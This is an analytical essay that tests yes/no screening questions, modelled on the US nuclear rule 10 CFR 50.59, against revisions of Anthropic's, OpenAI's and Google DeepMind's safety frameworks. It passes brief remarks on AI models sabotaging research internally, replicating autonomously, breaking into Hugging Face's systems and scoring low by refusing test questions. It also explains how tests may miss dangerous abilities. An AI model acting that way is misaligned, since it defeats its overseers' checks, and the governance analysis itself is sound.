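# Testing screening questions on past revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

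## Developers' safety frameworks and their revisions, 2024 to 2026

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which model abilities it would consider dangerous and what precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to write such frameworks. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea.

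Every one of those documents provides for updates, and the three developers above have updated theirs often. From October 2024 to July 2026 they issued a total of twelve revisions, which are new published versions of a framework. Each revision contains a number of changes, which are single provisions that the developer altered, added or deleted. These range from corrections of typing errors to changes that determine whether a company has to hold back a model. A screening question is a short yes-or-no question used to pick out the changes that need fuller review, and the twelve past revisions can be used to test how well such questions work.

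### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

A framework works in four steps. It first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger precautions. A test then shows whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the framework requires a safeguard, which may protect against misuse or theft of the model, or against misbehaviour by it. Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough to go ahead.

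Under OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the threshold for biological weapons when it can help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this with automated evaluations and slower studies led by experts. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

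The parts of a safety framework depend on one another, so a developer can weaken the framework by changing any one part and leaving the rest of the text alone. A strong safeguard does no good if testing did not detect the capability that requires it, and a good test does little if the person who reviews the result can approve the model anyway.

The three companies use much the same chain with different names for its parts:

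- **Anthropic**, up to version 2.2 of the RSP, wrote of Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards, with the safeguards in graded sets named AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3). Since version 3.0 it has put its thresholds in a table of plans and industry-wide recommendations and assessed models in periodic Risk Reports, which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve.
- **OpenAI** has High and Critical thresholds in what it calls Tracked Categories, records its tests in Capabilities Reports and its protections in Safeguards Reports, and leaves the decision to OpenAI Leadership.
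- **Google DeepMind** has Critical Capability Levels, "early warning evaluations", security and deployment mitigations, and an "appropriate governance function" that it does not identify.

### The revisions under test

The table groups the versions by developer and includes the first version of each framework as the starting text for comparison. The descriptions of size are the developers' own. Anthropic's come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the notes it posted with successive versions (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's come from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's come from *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

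| Version | Date | Developer's description of its size | Published help for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Starting text | Archived text |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No size; "a more flexible and nuanced approach" | Changelog |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | "minor updates" | Changelog |
| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | "a minor revision" | Changelog, marked-up version |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "a comprehensive rewrite" | One-line changelog entry, announcement |
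| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | "two minor updates" | Changelog, marked-up version |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No size; three additions | Changelog, marked-up version |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No overall size; "minor" for terminology only | Changelog, marked-up version |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No size; "five changes" | Changelog, marked-up version |
| Preparedness Framework, first version | December 2023 | Starting text | None needed |
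| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | An "update" with "targeted improvements" | Announcement |
| Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Starting text | Archived text |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | None in the version list, only a date | Archived text |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | "our most comprehensive approach yet" | Announcement |
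| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No size; new capability levels and "more detail" | Six-item change list |

These labels are a poor guide to what a revision does. "Minor" seems to refer to the amount of text changed. Version 2.2 of the RSP amended only one footnote, but that footnote specified which insiders Anthropic's security has to stop. Google DeepMind's "most comprehensive" describes the framework's scope, not how much its wording differs from the previous version.

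Anthropic's list looks complete, because version 3.4 is still current on its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, the list of versions on Google DeepMind's safety page ended at 3.1, and no later version seems to have appeared since.

OpenAI's case is less settled. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it "will evolve" its framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* added that in July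 OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

OpenAI did not publish a draft of the new version or a date for it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used its April 2025 framework (version 2) to rate Astra Critical. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its November overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has no section on a new version. Version 2 therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, and it is the latest OpenAI text available for testing.

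### The public record of changes

Anthropic keeps the fullest record of the three. It links to every version since 1.0 from one page, and for five of its eight revisions it also posts a redline, a copy that marks deletions and insertions since the previous version. The policy ends with a changelog. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to record changes there whenever it updates the policy, and to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

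The record of changes is least detailed for version 3.0, where readers need it most. That revision has no redline, and its changelog entry consists of the words "comprehensive rewrite" and a link to a summary, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The missing redline is partly excusable, since a redline of a complete rewrite would show nearly everything struck out and replaced. But without one, readers have to work out, provision by provision, which of the old promises have a successor in the new text and which are gone. Version 2.0 has no redline either. Its changelog has eleven headings, which Anthropic presents as the most notable changes, so there were others.

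Anthropic's two accounts of the same revision can differ. Its web note on version 2.1 covers three changes, all additions or clarifications. The changelog also records a change that the web note omits, in which Anthropic dropped a commitment to define in advance the tests for the next safety level.

Since version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic has kept some of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals it can amend without issuing a new version of the RSP. Comparing only successive versions of the RSP will therefore miss these edits. Anthropic does archive the old goals. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic completed that goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

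OpenAI has revised its framework once. It published the new text with an announcement, and most of the announcement's six headings cover what the new version contains. The announcement mentions one removal, of risks from persuasive AI, which OpenAI now handles elsewhere. It does not show the old and new wording side by side, so readers have to find the December 2023 document and compare the two themselves. OpenAI has also begun to set new internal rules by blog post. In August 2026 it required a new form of monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. This tightened its practice, but a comparison of the two published versions would not show it.

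Google DeepMind has dated texts for all four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* but, until recently, had very little else. The "Past Updates and Changes" section of version 3.0 lists only two version numbers and their dates. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains the first actual list of changes, which has six items and is incomplete. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", but version 3.1 replaces "updated" with "reviewed", a change that the list omits.

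*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research institute GovAI, notes that version 3.1 is the only version without a press release. Google DeepMind did add a short note to its September 2025 announcement, but readers would have to know to look there. Readers can get a little outside help with the older versions, such as the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents.

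### Why developers revise, and why critics watch

The main reason developers give for revising their frameworks is that they wrote the rules early and have learned since. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their framework a "living document". Google DeepMind calls the research behind its own "early and evolving" and expects the framework "to evolve substantially". This reason is fair, because the companies had to write rules for abilities that no model yet had, and some of the wording has proved unclear or incomplete in use. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0, first because readers could interpret the phrase about doubling the rate of progress in two ways, and then because further discussion raised a case the text did not settle. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

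Developers revise some rules because they have had trouble keeping them. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found a small number of lapses, including a round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, poorer tests, which may well be right. But a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would make the same change, and readers can't tell from the text of the revision which reason applied.

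Competition is the other reason developers have revised their frameworks. Anthropic explained version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. OpenAI's version 2 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Google DeepMind argues that some of its mitigations help society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

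Critics watch the revisions because a framework is largely a promise that the developer can rewrite. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind needs an outsider's agreement to change its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with a formal role in the company's governance. At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes.

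How much this matters depends on how firm the original promise was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* interprets the early versions as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. A personal post published the day version 3.0 came out, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that some people would be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". It responded that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a good reply to anyone who thought the RSP could never change, but it is less useful to readers who accepted that it could and want to know which promises were dropped.

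The wording also has practical effects. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, its first pause over safety. When it announced the pause, it also promised to change the framework.

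According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act build partly on developers' safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI now meet some of these duties through separate compliance documents, so loosening a safety framework does not necessarily loosen a developer's legal obligations.

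## The screening questions and how an answer is checked

Most changes in a revision matter little, so a reader who studies them all equally closely will spend most of the time on unimportant ones. Nuclear regulators face the same problem, because plant operators keep altering equipment and procedures, and a regulator that had to approve every alteration would have little time for other work. The United States deals with this through a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, and the five screening questions for safety frameworks borrow their form from it.

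### The nuclear rule

The regulation dates from 1962. It relies on a safety analysis report, which a plant's operator submits to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and keeps up to date. The report describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand, with calculations of the radiation people would receive. The rule as it stood in July 2026 is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It allows an operator to change what the report describes without asking the NRC if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment.

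Operators first screen each change by asking whether it could harm a safety function, the way the plant performs that function, or the analysis showing that the function works. They apply the eight criteria only if it could. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft from the industry's trade body, gives the example of an emergency-cooling valve that normally stands open. An operator can fit a different mechanism that does the same job of moving the valve without further evaluation. But keeping the valve closed and having it open automatically when pressure falls would need evaluation, because it would make the emergency cooling less reliable.

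The size of the harm does not matter at this stage. *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095* (Byrne, 2000), a utility executive's submission to the NRC, enclosed proposed industry wording under which any change with an adverse effect goes on to evaluation, and the size of the effect is considered only then. An operator who cannot conclude that a change has no adverse effect must also evaluate it, according to the NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001).

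The table gives the eight criteria in short form, with the nearest equivalent for an AI safety framework.

| Would the change… | Nearest equivalent for a safety framework |
|---|---|
| (i) make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent? | None, since there is no calculated frequency to compare |
| (ii) make a failure of safety equipment more than minimally likelier? | A weaker safeguard, judged from the wording |
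| (iii) more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident? | None, since there is no calculated dose |
| (iv) more than minimally increase the dose from an equipment failure? | None, for the same reason |
| (v) make a different type of accident possible? | None, since there is no approved list of analysed accidents |
| (vi) make an equipment failure with a different result possible? | None, for the same reason |
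| (vii) exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | A change to a capability threshold |
| (viii) depart from the method of analysis in the safety report? | A change to how the developer tests its models |

For radiation doses, the NRC's guidance for inspectors gives a numerical test for "more than minimal". An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, with a lower ceiling for some accidents. If the limit were 25 units and the calculated dose 5, the gap would be 20, and a change could raise the dose to 7 without the operator needing approval.

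Nobody can do this calculation for a safety framework, because a framework has no approved safety analysis with figures for each accident. The only baseline is the previous version of the text. Developers also don't need a regulator's approval. An operator's "yes" leads to a licence application, but a "yes" to a question about a framework can only lead to a closer reading by whoever is asking, such as a board member, a legislator or a journalist.

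The criteria on barrier limits and methods of analysis carry over better, because neither depends on measuring a small increase in danger. Any change an operator makes to a barrier limit triggers review. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which adopted the present wording, explained that without the criterion on methods, an operator could revise the analysis first and then find that a later change to the plant no longer needs approval.

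The industry guidelines illustrate this with a calculated peak pressure of 45 pounds per square inch and a limit of 50. An operator may adopt a revised method that gives 48 without approval, but needs approval for one that gives 40, because the lower result leaves more room under the limit for later changes even though the plant is no safer. A developer gains room in much the same way when it rewrites its tests so that its models appear further from a threshold.

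The screening questions have to cover a safety framework's provisions on who makes decisions, because those provisions are in the same document as its thresholds and safeguards. By contrast, the NRC excludes reporting lines, job titles and other administrative matters from its nuclear rule, section 50.59, partly because a separate regulation governs many of them.

The nuclear industry has already adapted the rule once for plants with a different kind of safety case. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) keeps the logic of section 50.59 but uses its own nine criteria, for new reactor designs whose safety cases are based on estimates of the probability of accidents. Adapting the rule to AI frameworks is a much larger change, because those reactors still have a safety analysis and a regulator.

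### Five questions

The history of section 50.59 gives some reason to be careful with wording. Until 1999, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", even slightly. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that operators had to seek approval for many changes with little or no effect, and withdrew some beneficial changes to avoid the process. NRC staff (1997) found that they and the operators interpreted the rule differently where its meaning was unclear.

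The 1999 revision added definitions, and the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) accepted the industry's guidelines as a way to comply. The NRC was still clarifying some of the screening examples in 2021.

The five questions for safety frameworks are short, and each has a name for what it tests:

1. Safeguards: Does the change remove, weaken or delay a required safeguard?
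2. Thresholds: Does the change move, blur or drop a capability threshold?
3. Detection: Does the change make a dangerous capability likelier to go unnoticed?
4. Conditions: Does the change let a commitment lapse, or turn it into an aim?
5. Oversight: Does the change alter who decides, or who can see the evidence?

The screening questions are a working set for this test. They have no official standing, and another set might well do better. Four of them follow the steps of a framework, with one each for the threshold, the test, the safeguard and the decision. The fifth covers conditions, because a developer can leave all four steps in place and still release itself from them.

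A safeguard counts as delayed if, for example, the developer used to have to put it in place before training and now has to do so only before release. A threshold counts as blurred if a revision replaces a definite level with one that requires more judgement. Adding a threshold for a new danger does not move an existing one, so the answer is "no".

The detection question is the closest of the five to a question about risk, so anyone answering "yes" has to cite a change in the text, such as one that makes a required test rarer, later, narrower or easier for a dangerous model to pass. For the conditions question, a commitment lapses if the new text adds an exception to it, and it becomes an aim if "will" changes to "intends to" or "recommends". In the oversight question, "evidence" means test results, risk assessments and the reasons for a decision. The people who can see it may be directors,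 outside experts or the public.

The answer to the thresholds and oversight questions is "yes" whether a change loosens or tightens a provision. This follows the treatment of barrier limits in section 50.59. It also helps because readers often can't tell whether a reworded threshold has gone up or down. For example, Anthropic's phrase about doubling the rate of progress is ambiguous, so any clearer wording would raise the threshold on one reading of the phrase and lower it on the other. The drawback is that these questions will also flag some changes that only make a framework stricter.

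### From a revision to an answer

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the revision into changes. List every provision that the developer altered, added or deleted. Treat provisions as one change only if they cannot work apart, as with a new term and its definition. The NRC makes the same exception for alterations to a plant that are "not separable for functional reasons".
2. Match the old text to the new. Start from the old version and look for a successor to each provision anywhere in the new one, because a deletion leaves no trace in the new text. If a provision has moved to a separate document, count it as deleted unless the framework still binds the developer to it.
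3. Ask all five questions of each change. Include its effects on provisions whose own wording stayed the same.
4. Judge each change alone. An improvement elsewhere in the revision cannot cancel a "yes".
5. Write down each answer, with both passages and a reason. If the reader cannot rule out a "yes", the answer is "yes".

A "yes" to any one of the five questions flags the change for a fuller review, but does not mean the change is bad.

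The list in the first step has to include edits that look trivial. The nuclear industry's guidelines exempt corrections and clarifications that don't change the meaning, and also the removal of "excessive detail" from the safety report. Exempting the removal of detail would be a mistake here, because a detail in a safety framework, such as the number of months between tests, may be the commitment itself.

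Indirect effects are easy to overlook. In the NRC's example, a safety report describes a pump without mentioning its bearings, but an operator who changes the bearings still has to ask whether the pump will work as described. Changes to definitions and footnotes can affect a safety framework in the same way. Anthropic's amended footnote on insiders affected the provision that required the security safeguards without changing that provision's wording. A search for the word "safeguard" would not have found the amendment.

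The rule of judging each change alone also comes from the nuclear guidance. The NRC does not let an operator use a safety improvement to avoid review of another change that would need approval by itself. Likewise, if a single change makes an accident milder but more frequent, the lower severity cannot offset the higher frequency.

The written reason lets a reviewer check the answer. For full evaluations against the eight criteria, the NRC requires the operator to record enough for an independent reviewer to follow the reasoning without consulting the person who wrote it, and it does not accept a checklist. The same standard suits the five questions and should apply to every answer, including "no". In reply to public comments on its guidance, the NRC said that its inspection procedures also cover changes that operators have screened out. Inspectors need to look at these changes to find any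 that were wrongly screened out.

### Looser text and higher risk

Testing the screening questions requires a second, independent judgement of whether each change made the text looser. A change is a loosening if there is at least one possible case in which the old text required an action and the new text does not. "Action" includes holding back, such as not releasing a model. To establish a loosening, a reader has to describe such a case, but it need not be likely. A change that tightens a rule in most situations and relaxes it in one is therefore still a loosening.

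A question can raise a false alarm by flagging a change that is not a loosening, or miss a loosening by not flagging it. Each question will have many misses on its own, since the thresholds question, for example, is not meant to flag a weaker safeguard. The serious misses are the loosenings that none of the five questions flags.

None of these definitions mentions danger. A reader can check whether the text now demands less by comparing two documents. Whether the risk has gone up is a separate question, which depends on what the developer does in practice, how capable its models are, who might misuse them and what protections exist outside the framework. Few outsiders know enough about these factors to judge, and the developer itself may be unsure.

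A revision can loosen a framework's requirements without raising the risk. Anthropic's move to a six-month interval between evaluations loosened the requirement, since testing after five months would have broken the old rule but would satisfy the new one. If the old deadline did lead to rushed tests, however, the risk may still have fallen. The risk can also rise while a framework stays the same, because the models become more capable.

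The NRC similarly had to separate whether a change is safe from whether it needs NRC approval. Before 1999, its rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question", which some people took to be a finding about safety. The NRC dropped the term to avoid this confusion. The Nuclear Energy Institute likewise calls section 50.59 a threshold for review and "not the final determination of safety".

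The NRC's latest plans for section 50.59 are an example of a looser text that may not be more dangerous. They are part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page package that Patel (2026) described in July 2026 in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An operator now generally needs a licence amendment to adopt a method of analysis that the NRC has not approved for the purpose, unless the change only revises the existing method and gives results that are conservative or essentially the same. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve an operator's programme for checking its computer models, and the operator could then adopt some new methods without further approval.

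That is a loosening by the definition above, because the current rule requires an amendment in some cases where the new one would not. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate methods, so the change could improve their safety analyses. Both claims can be correct, so a reader who has established that the change is a loosening still has to examine the NRC's argument.

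The package would also let operators use calculated risk, including the yearly frequency of reactor core damage, to show that an increase under the criteria on accident frequency and equipment failure is minimal. The package was probably still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. If the package takes effect, section 50.59 will rely more on calculated risk, which AI frameworks can't yet do.

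### One invented change, start to finish

Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "Before releasing a model, we will have our security staff spend 200 hours testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks." The next version replaces it with "Before releasing a model, we will test it on 5,000 automated cyberattack tasks." The same revision adds a definition of "automated cyberattack task" and, in another chapter, a new requirement to encrypt stored copies of the model.

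The definition has no use without the new testing provision, so the two count as one change. The encryption requirement works independently, so it counts as a separate change. The old testing sentence has a clear replacement, so the texts are easy to match.

The answer to four of the questions is "no" for the testing change. The safeguards and the level of cyberattack ability that triggers them are unchanged. The developer still says it "will" test, and the new text adds no exceptions. Under both texts, the developer's own staff run the tests, and the same managers receive the results and make the decision.

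The detection question is harder to answer. Five thousand automated tasks may cover many kinds of attack that a few specialists wouldn't have time to try. But a specialist can notice a half-successful attack and build on it, while an automated task usually records only a pass or a failure. A model that needs a little human help to break into a network could therefore fail every task and still be dangerous. The developer might say that its tasks account for this, and two careful readers could disagree about whether to believe it.

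Under section 50.59, the operator would have to show that the revised analysis gave conservative or essentially the same results, or that the NRC had approved the new method. The invented developer has published no comparison of its two methods on the same model, so the reader cannot rule out that the new test is less strict, and the answer is "yes". The reader should record the missing comparison as the reason, so that a later reader can change the answer if the developer publishes one.

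The check for a loosening is simpler and looks for a case that the new text allows but the old text did not. Here, the developer could run all 5,000 tasks while its specialists do no testing. The old text required 200 hours of their work and the new text does not, so the change is a loosening and the flag is correct. If the reader had trusted the developer and answered "no", the change would have counted as a miss for all five questions. If the new version had kept the 200 hours and added the tasks, there would have been no such case, and a flag would have been a false alarm.

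The five questions are answered separately for the encryption requirement, and every answer is "no". The requirement makes theft harder, which may be a real improvement, but it does not affect whether a test detects a dangerous ability, so the testing change stays flagged. It is still unknown whether the company's models are now more dangerous, and the automated tasks could turn out to be the better test.

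### Judging clauses one at a time

Someone who has helped write a safety framework is likely to object that its clauses only make sense together. A developer might relax a safeguard because it has lowered the threshold at which the safeguard applies, or test less often because it now monitors its models continuously. If each change is judged separately, the relaxed safeguard and the less frequent testing look like weaker commitments. A complete rewrite would produce dozens of flags even if the new framework were stricter overall, and developers might keep bad rules to avoid being flagged.

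Operators made much the same case to the NRC before the 1999 revision, and some wanted to evaluate changes together whenever they belonged to a single project. The NRC accepted many of their ideas, but it worried that parts of a combined change could offset one another and make it seem that nothing needed approval. Its later guidance allows joint review only for changes that depend on each other to work.

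This also seems right for safety frameworks. A flag only opens a review. The objection is sound about how to judge a framework, but that judgment belongs in the review, where reviewers can weigh a relaxed safeguard against a lower threshold. If the screener could offset one against the other, the trade would pass without anyone examining whether it was fair. A developer with a good reason for the trade loses little by having to state it.

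However, this reply is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear operator's flagged change goes to a regulator with the staff to examine it and the authority to approve it. A flag on an AI developer's revision may not lead to any review, and a published list of unexamined flags will look like a list of faults. Anyone publishing such a list should therefore include the reason for each flag and any provision the developer offers in exchange.

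## Does the revision lower a required safeguard?

The safeguards question is whether a change removes, weakens or delays a required safeguard. To answer it, a reader imagines a model that is over the capability threshold in both versions and compares the protection each version requires for it. The answer is "yes" if the new version requires less, or if its description of the protection is so much less specific that the reader can't rule this out.

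This question should be answered as if the threshold had not changed, which keeps it separate from the question about thresholds. For example, version 1.0 of the RSP required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation at that threshold. The change left the ASL-3 safeguards as they were but required them for fewer models, so the answer to the safeguards question is "no" and the answer to the thresholds question is "yes". The two questions also call for different reviewers, since a security engineer can judge whether a safeguard has been weakened but may know little about which models need it.

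### From a list of controls to a stated outcome

In version 1.0, Anthropic spelled out much of what ASL-3 would involve. The company would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, including those from its own staff's use. It would put multi-party controls on sensitive systems so that no employee could act alone. It would also search its premises for signs of intrusion, limit queries per set of credentials, and set up decoys to detect attackers.

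Version 2.0 replaced most of this list with results that Anthropic has to achieve. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To guard against misuse, it must show through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. Each result has broad criteria, such as layered defences and audits. The wording on logs changed from 30 days to "any necessary retention".

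Anthropic made the change so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. There is a good case for this. If investigators needed 90 days of logs to trace a slow attack, a company that kept logs for 30 days would satisfy the old list and fail the new standard. A list written in 2023 also leaves out any defence invented later, and staff can work through it without asking whether the weights are safe. Version 2.0 added a Safeguards Report, in which Anthropic must argue that its protections are good enough.

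The case against is that the new standard would be much harder for outsiders, and even most employees, to check. An auditor can see whether the logs go back 30 days, but whether Anthropic is "highly protected" is a judgement that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make.

The defence also leaves out that the old text had a stated outcome as well as a list. Version 1.0 required security good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". Anthropic therefore kept an outcome and deleted most of the list, rather than replacing a list with an outcome.

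The revision also narrowed the required outcome. The new standard no longer covers state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, a change the changelog describes as clarifying which attackers are in scope. If such a programme could steal the weights cheaply, Anthropic would have failed the old standard but could still meet the new one.

Replacing a firmly required control with an outcome is therefore a loosening, even if the new approach produces better security. Some of the deleted details were not requirements, so removing them was not a loosening. Anthropic had written that it "expect[ed]" red-teaming to take many dozens of expert hours per topic, and it gave a patching time only as an example of acting promptly.

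### Other safeguards that version 2.0 relaxed

ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models at the time. Under version 1.0, it included monitoring for large-scale attempts to extract a model's details, such as distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers. Version 2.0 dropped the commitment to protect against distillation and other scaled attacks. Anthropic argued that models at ASL-2 had not reached a harmful capability threshold, so copying one would not be dangerous. That argument about risk is reasonable, although it assumes the tests put the model at the right level. The revision still lowers a required safeguard, because Anthropic could now stop the monitoring without breaking its policy.

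Version 2.0 also relaxed the ASL-3 rules for trusted users. Deployments to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming. Anthropic would instead require access controls and monitoring when a model was used internally, for safety testing, or by sufficiently trusted customers.

This changed less for outside experts than for Anthropic's own staff. Version 1.0 already allowed vetted users, such as cancer researchers, to access potentially harmful biology capabilities under close oversight, but it applied its deployment measures to internal use as well. Taken literally, that was circular, because a model had to pass red-teaming before anyone used it internally, and red-teaming is itself an internal use. Anthropic had a good reason to fix this, but it could have exempted testing alone. Instead, it exempted all internal use, provided that the alternative controls give "equivalent levels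 of assurance".

The changelog omits another loosening. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would stop supplying a released model to new customers if it discovered that the model was more capable than tests had shown and had reached the next level. The newer text lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures, such as blocking some responses, for use until the full ASL-3 safeguards are ready. These measures must give the same assurance as ASL-3, and Anthropic must withdraw the model if the measures can't control the risk adequately. But Anthropic can keep signing up new customers, and the text sets no deadline for replacing the interim measures.

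### Which insiders ASL-3 security has to stop

The only footnote that Anthropic amended in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) deals with employees who might steal a model. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls for "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

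The footnote counts insiders as "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A disgruntled engineer with such access is therefore outside the scope of ASL-3 security, even without unusual skill or a foreign government's help. Such people are among the best placed to steal a model. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the groups that ASL-3 security must stop.

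Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that called for ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk. For automated AI research, it said the main concern is sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

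The point about jailbreaks is plausible, but the one about the number of employees is weak, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. The reason given for the research threshold is also too broad. If theft hardly matters there, it is unclear why Anthropic kept ASL-3 security as a requirement at all.

When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, it still described ASL-2 as the standard for all of Anthropic's models. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic lowered the ASL-3 standard just before having to meet it. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, since a company about to apply a rule for the first time is also likely to find out which parts are unnecessary.

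The earlier deletion of the ASL-3 list made this change easier. The list in version 1.0 required multi-party controls, which protect against the employees whom version 2.2 excludes. If Anthropic had kept that requirement, the new footnote would have contradicted it. Because the requirement was gone by May 2025, Anthropic could narrow the standard by editing one footnote.

### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models

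In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model's risk from low to critical, both with and without protections. It could release a model only if the score with protections, called the post-mitigation score, was medium or below, and could continue developing the model only if that score was high or below.

Under the ceiling at medium, OpenAI could release a highly capable model if protections brought its score down to medium or below. OpenAI suggested limiting access to trusted parties as one such protection. Version 2 removed the ceiling. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability once it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

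The revision changed the test of whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose a protected model still gives help at the High level in some evaluations, but the Safety Advisory Group concludes that monitoring would catch anyone who misused it. The old rule would block the release because the post-mitigation score is too high. The new rule would allow it, so the revision loosens the test.

OpenAI can reply that the new test is more thorough. Its Safeguards Report has to identify the ways severe harm could happen, match each one with safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. It covers both malicious users and models that cause harm on their own. Under the old test, a model could get a low post-mitigation score because it refused the test questions, even if a determined user could get past the refusals. OpenAI did plan to test for the worst known case,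 which would have reduced this problem. The new process may well be better, but it has no fixed score at which a release must stop.

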